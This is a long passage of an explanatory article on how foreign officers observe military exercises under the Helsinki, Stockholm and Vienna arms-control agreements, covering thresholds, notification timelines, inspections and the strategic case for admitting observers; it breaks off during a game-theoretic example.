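# Foreign Observation of Military Exercises Under Arms-Control Agreements, and Its Extension to Military AI

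## What military observation is and how it began

In arms-control agreements, military observation means that foreign officers watch an army's exercise at the host state's invitation. The Vienna Document, an agreement covering Europe and Central Asia, requires states to invite observers when an exercise exceeds a set size. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum that includes the United States, Canada and Russia. The practice dates from the Cold War, when NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact trained large armies within reach of each other and neither side could be sure that the other's exercises were not preparations for an attack.

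On 15 September 2025, two lieutenant colonels in US Air Force uniform arrived at the Borisovsky training ground in Belarus, where Belarusian and Russian troops were holding a joint exercise called Zapad-2025. "We'll show you whatever you're interested in, whatever you want," the Belarusian defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, told them, according to The Moscow Times' *US Military Officers Visit Belarus to Observe Zapad 2025 Exercises* (2025). *US military officers observe Russia-Belarus war games*, a Reuters story carried by Devdiscourse, describes fighter jets, attack drones and helicopters flying over while infantry fired mortars and rode into combat on motorcycles. The Pentagon confirmed the visit the next day. The United States had not accepted such an invitation since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters' *US military confirms it sent observers to Russia-Belarus war games*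 (2025).

Belarus said it had invited foreign observers for "openness and transparency", and any state may do the same for an exercise of any size. Where an agreement makes the invitation compulsory, observers are to confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character" and that it matches the notification, the written notice that other states received beforehand. This wording has hardly changed since 1986. Observers can check an exercise against its notification largely by counting and comparing. Deciding whether it is threatening is much harder, because they must judge its purpose, and an army rehearsing an attack needs many of the same troops and vehicles in the same places as an army about to launch one. Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* notes that nearly 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus in early 2022 for joint exercises that masked preparations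 for the invasion of Ukraine.

### Observation and other ways of watching an army

Diplomats classify military observation as a confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM), an agreed step that makes a state's military conduct easier for other states to understand without cutting its forces. Johan Jørgen Holst, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, defined the older term "confidence-building measures" in 1983 as "arrangements designed to enhance" assurance of mind and belief in the trustworthiness of states.

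*Building Confidence and Security in Europe* (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, 1986) condenses the publicly stated American and NATO objectives into three: to inhibit the use of military threats for political intimidation, to reduce misunderstanding and miscalculation, and to make surprise attack less likely. Observers can help reduce misunderstanding. They help prevent surprise attack only if an attacker would find it awkward to prepare in front of them or would reveal its intentions by keeping them out.

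Observation is easy to confuse with several other arrangements that let one state look at another's forces. In an observation, the host state invites the visitors and sets the programme. In an inspection, the visiting state chooses an area and asks to see it, and the receiving state must admit a small team unless it has already used up its yearly quota. From 12 to 14 August 1988, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops at several places in East Germany. Evaluation visits are more limited. Visitors spend up to one working day at a unit's home base and check what they find against the data its state has declared. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2020), the Pentagon body that supports American units when inspectors arrive, lists inspections, evaluation visits and observation visits as separate items within the Vienna Document.

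Overflights have their own treaty, the Treaty on Open Skies, under which member states fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. States can use satellites without a treaty or an invitation. In arms-control texts, satellites are among the "national technical means", the remote sensors a state operates by itself. The states that agreed on compulsory observation in 1986 also recognised that such means could help to monitor compliance. Satellite images can show how many vehicles are in a field, but observers can ask the commander what the vehicles are doing there.

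### Helsinki, 1975

The rules began in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the OSCE. The Soviet Union had been proposing an all-European security treaty since 1954, at first with the United States only as an observer. NATO's members insisted on full American and Canadian participation, among other conditions, and got it. On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, 35 states in all, signed the Helsinki Final Act.

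The Final Act's military provisions were limited. In the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, the part of the Act that deals with manoeuvres, the signatories undertook to notify one another 21 days ahead of any manoeuvre exceeding 25,000 troops, but they described even this as resting on "a voluntary basis". Invitations to observers were also voluntary, and they were bilateral. The host decided whom to invite, how many could come and what conditions they would have to accept, so it could invite friendly states and leave out its rivals.

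The geographic limits favoured the Soviet Union. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to give notice only of manoeuvres held within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant, so the Soviet army could exercise in most of the country's European territory without giving notice.

The signatories at Helsinki also had only a general aim in exchanging observers, which was to "promote contacts and mutual understanding". They did not ask the observers to verify anything. The visits were a form of military diplomacy, and a host that treated its guests well had done everything the text required.

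### Stockholm, 1986

A follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ran from November 1980 to September 1983, called for stricter measures. These were to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and to cover all of Europe as far as the Urals. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, which prints the eventual agreement with a history of the talks, calls the extension to the Urals a significant step. By agreeing to these terms, the Soviet Union accepted the principle of verification on its European territory three years before it accepted inspectors there.

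The conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984. Within a week, NATO's 16 members proposed a package of six measures, including 45 days' notice of exercises, observers at every notified activity, and on-site inspection. The participants spent the next year and a half arguing about what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted declarations, such as renewed promises not to use force, while NATO wanted procedures.

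NATO got most of the procedures it wanted, but in weaker form. The Stockholm Document required 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, provided that they formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. If the exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, the host also had to invite up to two observers from every participating state. States therefore had to announce some smaller exercises without having to invite observers. The rules were also looser for exercises that a host launched without advance notice to its own troops. The host had to notify the other states only when the troops set off, and had to admit observers only if the activity lasted more than 72 hours.

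The Stockholm Document also gave observers the job of confirming that an exercise is non-threatening and matches its notification. The host had to brief them daily, provide maps, show them the major combat units and, where possible, let them talk to commanders and troops. It could refuse to show them "restricted locations, installations or defence sites", and every later version has kept some form of this exemption.

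### Why the Soviet Union accepted inspection

Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspections because they regarded them as legalized spying. In August 1986 the Soviet ambassador in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, told the conference, "We could . . . agree to the conduct of on-site inspections." The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks* reported that after two and a half years of near-stalemate, delegates now expected a deal before the closing date of 19 September.

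Eleven days before the deadline, Moscow called Grinevsky and his military adviser, General Viktor Tatarnikov, home for urgent consultations. Western diplomats expected them to return with permission to make the last concessions, while Warsaw Pact delegates said that Moscow had gone as far as it could and had got nothing comparable from NATO, according to Reuters' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*. The Western diplomats were right. The delegates stopped the conference clock on the evening of 19 September to meet the Madrid deadline on paper, and adopted the document on 22 September.

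Part of the explanation is that no agreement was possible without inspection. The Madrid mandate called for verification, and in August a State Department spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*, repeated that on-site inspection "must be an integral part of any Stockholm agreement". But NATO had been asking for it since January 1984, so the demand explains why Moscow had to accept inspection to get an agreement but not why it did so in 1986.

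The Soviet leadership changed in March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took office. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) dates the Soviet concessions to the period after that and sets them in their domestic and international context. The Geneva summit between Gorbachev and President Reagan in November 1985 gave the talks a political push, and around the same time the delegations finally split into working groups and began drafting seriously.

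Soviet policy on verification was also changing in the nuclear talks. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that General Nikolai Chervov, a Soviet arms-control expert, said on West Berlin television in February 1986 that Moscow would destroy its SS-20 missiles in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO matched the move. Military leaders as well as civilian reformers contributed to the change. The plan for worldwide nuclear abolition that Gorbachev announced in January 1986 originated in the General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. The Soviet shift at Stockholm in August therefore looks more like part of a general change of policy than a concession that NATO's negotiators extracted there. The treaty of December 1987 that eliminated intermediate-range missiles also relied on on-site inspection.

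Limits on the inspections made them easier to accept. No state had to take more than three a year, or more than one a year from the same state. A team could have no more than four inspectors and 48 hours in the area, and it was escorted throughout. It had no access to sensitive points, defence installations, warships, military vehicles or aircraft. Until the quota of inspections ran out, however, Grinevsky said, "we would have to accept them". The receiving state had to answer a request within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons given.

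The *Los Angeles Times* article *Europe Security Pact Approved* described the result as the first time the Soviet Union had accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection. That overstated the agreement's effect, because a country the size of the Soviet Union had to accept only three inspections a year. But inspection did strengthen the observation system, since a state that failed to notify others of an exercise, or understated its size, now ran some risk of an uninvited visit by foreign officers.

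### The Vienna Documents and the thresholds

Negotiations resumed in Vienna in March 1989, and on 17 November 1990 the participating states adopted the first Vienna Document. It incorporated the Stockholm measures and added an annual exchange of data on forces, weapons and budgets, but left the thresholds for exercises unchanged. The Stockholm measures had allowed observers to bring their own binoculars, subject to the host's approval. CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) adds maps, photo and video cameras, dictaphones and hand-held night-vision devices to what they may bring, and encourages the host to take them up in a helicopter.

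Four more versions followed. The table gives the two thresholds for land forces at each stage, and its last column gives the thresholds for landings and parachute assaults.

| Agreement | Host must notify | Host must invite observers | Landings and parachute assaults (notify / invite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | No duty to invite | No separate threshold |
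| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | 3,000 / 5,000 troops |
| Vienna Document 1990 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Vienna Document 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 3,000 / 3,500 troops |
| Vienna Document 1994 | As 1992, or 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces | As 1992, or 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces | Unchanged, but now including helicopter landings |
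| Vienna Documents 1999 and 2011 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The troop thresholds have been lowered only once since Stockholm, in 1992, after the Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union had dissolved. Von Arx, who co-ordinated the later talks on updating the document, describes the 1992 revision in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (2012) as mainly a way of bringing in new member states. But the revision also closed an important gap in the observation rules. Until then, tank numbers could trigger notification but not observation, so a state could field 300 tanks and 16,000 troops, announce the exercise, and invite no observers. CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) added a tank threshold for observation.

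The 1994 version, as published by the OSCE, adds thresholds for armoured combat vehicles and artillery (guns, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres calibre or more). For these weapons, the threshold for announcing an exercise is the same as the threshold for opening it to observers. Under the same version, each state should make every effort, once in five years, to show the others a military facility, a formation or an exercise below the compulsory thresholds. The 1999 revision added chapters on defence planning and on regional measures, under which neighbours can agree on lower thresholds between themselves. It did not change the general thresholds (OSCE 2005).

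The 2011 version, which took effect on 1 December that year, ended an eleven-year deadlock over updating the document but mostly changed procedures. OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, an account of those talks, says that the thresholds "still reflect the realities of 1992" and do not account for how much European armies had shrunk since. As armies shrink, fewer exercises reach a fixed threshold, which makes it weaker.

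The states also promised in 2011 to reissue the document at least every five years, but they have not done so since. According to Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), Russia and the NATO members have each argued for modernising it, but never at the same time. Before 2014, Russia made proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 2007. When NATO members began to support modernisation later in the decade, Russia withdrew its proposals and demanded that NATO first end what Russia called its containment policy.

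### Who takes part, and where the rules apply

The 35 states of 1975 and 1986 had become 56 by 2011, as Albania joined and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up into successor states. Mongolia became the 57th in 2012. The Vienna Document binds them all "politically", which means that their governments have made a formal commitment to one another without signing a treaty. Parliaments do not ratify it, and a state that breaks it answers to the other governments, not to a court. Von Arx contrasts this with the CFE Treaty, which legally bound 30 states and limited what they could own. The Vienna Document covers nearly twice as many states but requires only openness.

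A political agreement can take effect quickly because it doesn't need ratification. The Stockholm Document came into force on 1 January 1987, about three months after its adoption, whereas the previous major East-West security agreement, the 1979 SALT II treaty on strategic nuclear arms, was never ratified. The disadvantage is that compliance depends on what other governments are prepared to do about a breach, and relations since 2022 have been so poor that they have little cooperation left to withhold.

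These duties apply only to activities inside the "zone of application". The zone covers all of Europe, including Russia as far east as the Ural Mountains, as well as the adjoining sea areas and airspace. Since 1992 it has also covered the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. The rules apply mainly to land forces. They cover air and naval units only when they take part in a land exercise or a landing, so states need not announce a purely naval exercise, however large. The United States and Canada are full participants, but their own territory lies outside the zone. American troops are therefore open to observation when they exercise in Germany or Poland but not in California, and Russian troops are not open to observation east of the Urals.

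## How an observation works under the Vienna Document

Whether a state must invite foreign officers to observe an exercise depends on how many troops and heavy weapons it plans to use. Weeks before the exercise begins, the host state counts them itself and compares the totals with the thresholds for notification in paragraph 40 of the OSCE's Vienna Document 2011 and those for observation in paragraph 47.4. The rest of Chapter VI and an annex set out how the visit should go.

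The Vienna Document is terse, so governments have to interpret it to apply it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), an instruction from the most senior American officers to their commands, goes through it paragraph by paragraph. The guidance covers the 1999 version, but the 2011 version kept the same thresholds and paragraph numbers for notification and observation. The guidance is one government's reading, and on some points it leaves American forces more freedom than a stricter reading would.

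### Counting the troops

The thresholds have not changed since the 1990s. The host gives notice of an exercise that reaches any one of 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. It invites observers if the exercise reaches any one of 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the lower thresholds for landings and parachute assaults (3,000 and 3,500 troops) to the "offensive potential" of such operations. Once the troops are on the ground, the ordinary thresholds apply to what they do.

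The figures apply to land forces "in the field" that take part in a single exercise under a single operational command. As under the Stockholm Document, the force must also form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take "in the field" to mean outside a garrison, and they consider a brigade present once its command post is in the field. The host then counts everyone in the field who answers to the exercise commander, including supply and repair units and troops from other countries. The exercise headquarters can stay indoors without affecting the count. Troops permanently stationed in the zone who take part from their own barracks do not count.

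The distinction between a base and the field matters to the United States because it sends reinforcements to Europe from outside the zone. If 10,000 American soldiers in two brigades land at a military airbase, the host does not have to notify anyone. If they then leave the base and assemble at a training area, the host must notify the other states of a "concentration" of forces. A civilian airport in temporary military use counts as the field, so the same soldiers arriving there could trigger a notification immediately. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the distinction protects the American ability to use European bases as a staging area for operations elsewhere. Planners also have some room to stay below a threshold because it applies to a single exercise under a single command.

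The host includes supporting air forces in the notification if it expects aircraft other than helicopters to fly 200 sorties or more.

### Giving notice

By 15 November, each state sends the others a calendar of the exercises it plans for the following year that are large enough to require notification, or a message that it plans none. A state must give more than a year's warning of any exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks, and it may not hold one that it has left off the calendar.

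The document also limits how often a state may hold large exercises. A state may hold at most one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years, and at most six of more than 13,000 in a single year, of which only three may exceed 25,000. Similar limits apply to tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery. The document calls these limits "constraining provisions". Unlike most of its other rules, they restrict what an army may do as well as requiring disclosure.

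The host state sends the formal notification at least 42 days before the exercise starts. It does so even if all the troops are foreign, so Germany gives notice of any notifiable American exercise on German soil. If the American contingent reaches a notification threshold by itself, the United States also notifies the other states.

Officials must start preparing well before the 42-day deadline. The Joint Chiefs of Staff start consulting the American regional commands 90 days before an exercise and want their figures at least 70 days before it. NATO members share drafts with one another about 60 days ahead. The State Department sends the final version to all participating states about 45 days ahead, over a dedicated OSCE communications network.

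The notification follows a set form that names the exercise, its general purpose, the states taking part, the level of headquarters in command, and the start and end dates. It also gives the numbers of troops, tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, helicopters and armoured vehicles carrying anti-tank missiles from each state. The host defines the exercise area by map coordinates and gives the dates of each phase.

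Observers will later compare the exercise with this form, so its wording limits what they can check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell American planners to be exact about numbers but general about units and missions. Planners should write "fleet" without saying which one, and "air to ground" instead of "battlefield air interdiction", which means air attacks on enemy forces that have not yet reached the fighting. An observer can check the number of tanks against such a notification, but will find little in it about what the aircraft are practising.

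### Inviting the observers

If the exercise will reach an observation threshold, the host also invites every other participating state to observe it, again 42 days ahead. Replies are due 21 days before the start. Each state may send up to two observers, military or civilian, including staff from its embassy in the host country. With 57 participating states, a host could in theory receive 112 observers.

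A host may delegate its duties to another state that has troops in the exercise. The United States relies on such arrangements because it has no territory in the zone and so can never be the host. When American troops exercise in Poland, for example, Poland sends the invitations, but American officers may brief and escort the observers. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the host state decides if the two governments disagree about what the rules require.

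When another state invites the United States, the regional command normally sends one officer of its own and one from the defence attaché's office in the host country. The command has to make sure the pair have the necessary languages, knowledge of the country and military expertise. If possible, it briefs them before they leave and debriefs them afterwards. They then have ten working days to write a report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the recipients, who include the State Department, the American delegation at NATO and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Observation is therefore also a recognised way of gathering information about a foreign army.

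During their mission, observers have the same privileges and immunities as diplomats. The host must also tell the troops in the exercise, and any other armed personnel in the area, who the observers are and why they are there. Otherwise, a sentry who found a foreign officer photographing tanks might reasonably try to arrest him.

### What the host must show

Paragraph 57 lists what the host has to provide so that the observers can confirm that the exercise is non-threatening and matches its notification.

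The programme opens with a briefing on the exercise's purpose, fictional scenario and main phases. The host has to point out any changes since the notification, which gives it a chance to explain a discrepancy before the observers find it. It also hands out a daily schedule and a map of the exercise area, at a scale of 1:250,000 or larger, showing where the forces are at the start. At 1:250,000, one centimetre represents 2.5 kilometres, so observers can use the map to follow the movements of brigades and battalions but not to locate individual vehicles.

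From then on, the host briefs the observers each day on how the exercise is developing and where they are on the map. If aircraft or ships are supporting the troops, officers from those services brief the observers on their part. The host has to show them combat and support units from every division taking part. Where possible, it should also take them to smaller units and let them talk to commanders and soldiers. Commanders are to explain their units' tasks and positions. The host provides transport, food and lodging, and a way for observers to contact their embassies.

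These conversations are probably the most useful part of the programme, because observers can compare a commander's explanation with what his troops are doing. If a battalion commander says his unit is defending a river crossing, his troops should be dug in near a river. The observers can also ask soldiers in the next unit the same question and see whether the answers agree. But the host chooses which units they visit and in what order, and it may keep them out of restricted locations.

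At the end of the visit, the observers discuss what they have seen with one another, officials of the host state, and officers from any other states with troops in the exercise. Each pair then reports to its own government. Chapter VI does not require a joint verdict, and two governments may draw different conclusions from the same visit.

The host also has an interest in what the observers conclude. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct American commands to ensure that the programme "clearly establishes the nonthreatening nature of the activity" and satisfies the observers' reasonable requests. This is not improper, since the visit is meant to reassure, but it means the observers are judging a programme whose organisers have been told what impression to give.

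### A worked example

Suppose a state plans a ten-day exercise from 10 to 19 September, with several brigades under one commander. Troops arrive over the first three days. The force exceeds 13,000 troops from day 4 to day 8, peaks at 14,000 troops and 280 tanks, and then shrinks as units go home.

The host has to give notice of the exercise because its 14,000 troops exceed the notification threshold of 9,000. Its 280 tanks would also require notice on their own, since the threshold for tanks is 250. The host has to invite observers as well, but only because of the number of troops, since the observation threshold for tanks is 300.

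| Date | What happens | What the host owes the other states |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November, the year before | The host completes its plans for the coming year | An entry in its annual calendar |
| 30 July | 42 days remain | Notification, and an invitation to all 56 other states |
| 20 August | 21 days remain | Nothing; the invited states' replies are due |
| 10–12 September (days 1–3) | Troops arrive, but fewer than 13,000 are in the field | No observation |
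| 13–17 September (days 4–8) | The force exceeds 13,000 and peaks at 14,000 | Observation, with daily briefings |
| 18–19 September (days 9–10) | Units leave, and the force is below 13,000 | No observation |

The 30 July deadline depends on when the first troops deploy. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the host counts back from the first day of the first phase, even if the force is still below the notification threshold that day. Under paragraph 52, the host has to let observers watch from when the exercise reaches the threshold until its numbers fall below that level for the last time. If 1,500 troops left on day 6 and returned on day 7, the observers would stay throughout.

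Small changes to the plan have large effects. If the host fielded 20 more tanks from day 2 to day 9, the exercise would reach the tank threshold, and the observers would see eight days instead of five. If troop numbers peaked at 12,900 and the number of tanks stayed at 280, the host would still notify all 56 states but would not have to invite any of them.

Under the plan, the observers miss the force's arrival and departure. The host can choose to show them more, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for a programme covering every phase where practicable. But the compulsory period ends on 17 September, when almost 13,000 troops may still be in the field. A neighbour worried about an attack would most want to know whether those troops went home, and for that it has to rely on satellites, an inspection or the host's word.

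### Exercises without warning

The Vienna Document keeps the Stockholm exception for snap exercises, which begin without notice to the troops. Armies use these exercises to test readiness, and a notification six weeks earlier could warn the troops and defeat the purpose. Paragraph 41 therefore lets the host wait until the troops move before it notifies other states. Under paragraph 58, the exercise is open to observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours, and only after the first 72 hours.

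If the September exercise were a snap exercise, the other states would receive the notification on the morning of 10 September, and the first 72 hours would end on the morning of the 13th. The force exceeds 13,000 from that day until the 17th, so the host would have to admit observers for the same five days as before. The observers would have three days to reach the country instead of six weeks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the invitation must go out with the notification, which suggests that a host cannot wait until the 72 hours end to start making arrangements.

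If the host instead assembled the 14,000 troops at once and sent them home after three days, it would have to notify the other states but would not have to invite observers.

The exception depends on whether the troops know about the exercise in advance. A higher headquarters may have planned it for months, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that such exercises still stay off the annual calendar. American commands must warn the Joint Staff at least seven days before the start, so that the notification is ready to send when the troops move. Observers and neighbouring governments usually cannot tell whether the soldiers were surprised, so they have to accept the host's description.

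### Smaller exercises

Many exercises involve fewer than 9,000 troops. In 2006 the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, where governments negotiate changes to the Vienna Document, encouraged each state to give voluntary notice of its largest exercise below the thresholds. The United States declined. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ruled out such notices for all American exercises but were willing to discuss, case by case, what an ally could say about American troops in the ally's own exercise.

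Six years later, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reported on a draft resolution that called for lower notification thresholds. That October, the governments agreed to a smaller change. Under OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012), a state that has no notifiable exercise in a calendar year gives notice of one smaller exercise. The state chooses the exercise itself, guided by "military significance", and supplies the usual details 42 days ahead.

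Under the decision, countries with small armies still provide some information, when they might otherwise go years without notifying anything. But it adds no duty to invite observers, and it covers only exercises on a state's "national territory in the zone", so it places no obligation on the United States or Canada.

Observation of smaller activities remains voluntary. The five-yearly visits to a military facility, unit or smaller exercise (paragraphs 30.3 to 30.8) follow the rules for airbase visits. Each state may send up to two visitors, who receive an unclassified briefing, talk to personnel and discuss the visit with their hosts at the end. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask American commands to arrange one such visit in each five-year period and say the United States does not offer extra ones.

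States with combat aircraft must also open an airbase to visitors once every five years, for at least 24 hours. The visitors see the base at work and form an impression of how many sorties it flies and what types of mission. Air exercises without ground troops never reach an observation threshold, so these visits are the closest the document comes to letting foreigners watch an air force train. The host picks the date, and the visit is not tied to any particular air exercise.

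Under paragraph 16, a government can ask another state to explain any unusual and unscheduled military activity outside normal peacetime locations, without waiting for an invitation to observe it. The other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can call for a meeting, which must also take place within 48 hours, and then for a meeting of all participating states. Paragraph 18 encourages the state under suspicion to invite the others to visit. This procedure has no troop threshold, but the visit is voluntary, so the states with the most to hide can decline to offer one.

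### Inspections and evaluation visits

Observation depends on the host to announce an exercise and count its troops honestly. Chapter IX of the Vienna Document lets the other states check on the host through inspections and evaluation visits.

| | Observation | Inspection | Evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The exercise reaches an observation threshold | Another state asks | Another state asks |
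| What the visitors want to find out | Whether the exercise is non-threatening and matches its notification | Whether a notifiable activity is taking place in a chosen area | Whether the declared data on a unit are broadly right |
| Time on site | As long as the exercise stays at or above the threshold | Up to 48 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| Yearly limit | No separate limit | Three in each receiving state, and one from the same state | One for every 60 units declared, up to 15 |

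The main limits on inspections have not changed since Stockholm. A team still has at most four inspectors, who must be allowed in within 36 hours of the request, but they may now come from up to three states. The requesting state has to give a reason, though this has become a formality. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell American officials to cite "Paragraph 75 of the Vienna Document 1999", the paragraph that gives states the right to request an inspection.

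Suppose a neighbour distrusts the September exercise and wants to see whether the troops leave. If it requests an inspection at noon on 16 September, its team can enter the country by midnight on the 17th, just as the compulsory observation ends. The inspectors then have 48 hours in the area, enough to cover most of days 9 and 10. The neighbour could also send inspectors to an exercise of 12,900 troops to which it had not been invited, to judge whether the host had counted the troops correctly.

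But the host may already have used up its quota of three inspections a year, since any participating state can use one. A state that has accepted three early in the year can refuse further requests until January. A host can also postpone an inspection because of circumstances beyond its control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an earthquake, a hurricane and the Chernobyl nuclear accident as examples.

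Inspectors have less access in barracks than in the field. American commanders whose troops are training in the inspected area must brief the inspectors and let them see what the troops are doing. A commander whose unit is in garrison will give an unclassified talk as a gesture of goodwill. If the inspectors ask for more, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the escort should refuse and explain that American policy is to present only what they have just heard. Unlike observers, inspectors can decline the opening briefing and start work.

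States use evaluation visits to check units in barracks. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it declares. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the Vienna Document explains the purpose of these visits poorly. They describe it as giving other states an impression of whether the declared data are generally valid, in contrast to the strict accounting that the CFE Treaty required. They also want the visitors, particularly those from Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, to leave with a good impression of American forces and "our way of life".

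A state can postpone evaluation visits up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total. If the unit is away on exercise, the visitors can insist on seeing its empty barracks, or the receiving state can take them to the unit in the field. An evaluation visit in late September could therefore show whether one of the brigades from the exercise had returned to its base, but not where the other brigades had gone.

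## The case for admitting foreign observers

Many governments have asked for more observation, even though a host has to look after the observers and let foreign officers study its army. NATO's members pressed for it in the 1980s and again after 2014, and in 2019 a Russian author urged his government to open a major exercise completely to observers.

The official case for admitting observers is broad. According to the OSCE's *Who We Are*, states achieve military security through "greater military transparency and openness", and measures such as observation visits give early warning of conflict. The arms-control researcher Graef (2025) says confidence- and security-building measures aim to make armies more predictable and prevent unintended escalation. Such general claims are hard to test, but they rest on four more specific arguments, each of which depends on an assumption that may not hold.

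### Preventing false alarms

Military exercises look like preparations for an attack, so a neighbour may mistake one for the start of a war and mobilise, which may alarm the state holding the exercise. If the neighbour's officers can watch the exercise and confirm that it matches the notification, the neighbour has one less reason for alarm. Admitting observers therefore makes an unintended war less likely.

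The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small chance of surprise attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side takes account of what the other fears. Suppose state A thinks state B might attack. B knows this and worries that A will strike first to protect itself. A knows B is worried, and so has more reason to fear B. If fear multiplies like this, it helps to reduce the first suspicion before either side has reacted to it.

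NATO's exercises in the autumn of 1983 are a common example. The Soviet side misread one of them as possible cover for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, according to the OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace*. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, reports that in November the Soviet Union began to raise the readiness of its forces in Eastern Europe, including aircraft based in East Germany. According to Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, that year's exercises were unusual because the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights in radio silence, commands moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones, and staffs practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

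In 1983, observers could have dealt with part of this by watching the 19,000 soldiers leave their aircraft and following them into the field. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who advised his country's mission to the OSCE, notes in the OSCE's magazine that the Stockholm Document later required notice of significant forces arriving from outside Europe. But the case for admitting observers depends on their being able to see whatever is frightening the neighbour, and no host would let foreign officers watch it rehearse the release of nuclear weapons.

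If the argument is right, the present thresholds are hard to defend. Twelve thousand troops exercising beside a border may frighten a neighbour more than 13,000 far away, but only the larger exercise is open to observers. Richter wants states to update the thresholds and keep the special attention that the early agreements gave to border areas. In *Back to the Future*, Schaller (2018) cites the tense debates over Russia's Zapad 2017 exercise as evidence that governments still fear attacks disguised as exercises.

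Schaller would lower the thresholds considerably, since modern exercises rarely reach them. He would also drop the requirement that the troops be under a single operational command, so that a host could no longer avoid observers by running several smaller exercises at once. Because armies now simulate large parts of some exercises on computers, he proposes separate thresholds for the part of those exercises that takes place in the field.

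Governments have made similar proposals. In *The Future of the Vienna Document*, the Russian analyst Shakirov (2019) lists those made before a special meeting in November 2016, where the participating states failed to agree on a new version of the document. France, backed by every other member of the European Union, proposed lower thresholds for notification. Other proposals would have lowered the thresholds for observation. NATO's members mainly wanted a clearer view of Russian military activity and argued that worsening relations made the changes more urgent.

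### The invitation as a signal

A neighbour may also learn something from the invitation itself. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) contrasts a scheme for discovering the guilty with "a scheme for permitting the innocent to establish innocence". Inspectors trying to discover the guilty look for evidence of wrongdoing and presume innocence if they find none. A state trying to establish its innocence has to supply positive evidence of what it is doing, because its word alone will rarely be enough.

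In a Cold War essay that *Daedalus* printed decades later, Schelling (2005) observes that both superpowers shared an interest in avoiding war unless one of them had already decided to attack. He distinguishes an attacker, which has every reason to hide the truth, from a wrongly suspected state, which has a strong interest in showing it. He was writing about nuclear attack, but the distinction also applies to military exercises.

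A state preparing an attack and a state that is only training both have to escort foreign observers and keep some secrets from them, but only the first risks losing the advantage of surprise. Admitting observers is therefore riskier for a state preparing an attack, so a state that invites them is less likely to be planning one.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host is planning an attack. The neighbour will call up its reserves if the host refuses observers and stay calm if the host invites them. If the neighbour stays calm, a host that is only training gains 5 units because it avoids a crisis, and an attacker gains 12 because it would meet fewer troops. Either kind of host loses 2 units by hosting the visit. An attacker loses 40 units if the observers recognise its preparations. The observers never mistake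 an innocent exercise for preparations for an attack.

| Invented units | Host that is only training | Attacker, open visit | Attacker, tightly managed visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hosting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that observers recognise an attack in preparation | None to recognise | 50% | 10% |
| Expected loss from exposure | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Total expected cost of inviting | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Gain from a calm neighbour | 5 | 12 | 12 |
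| Better choice | Invite | Refuse | Invite |

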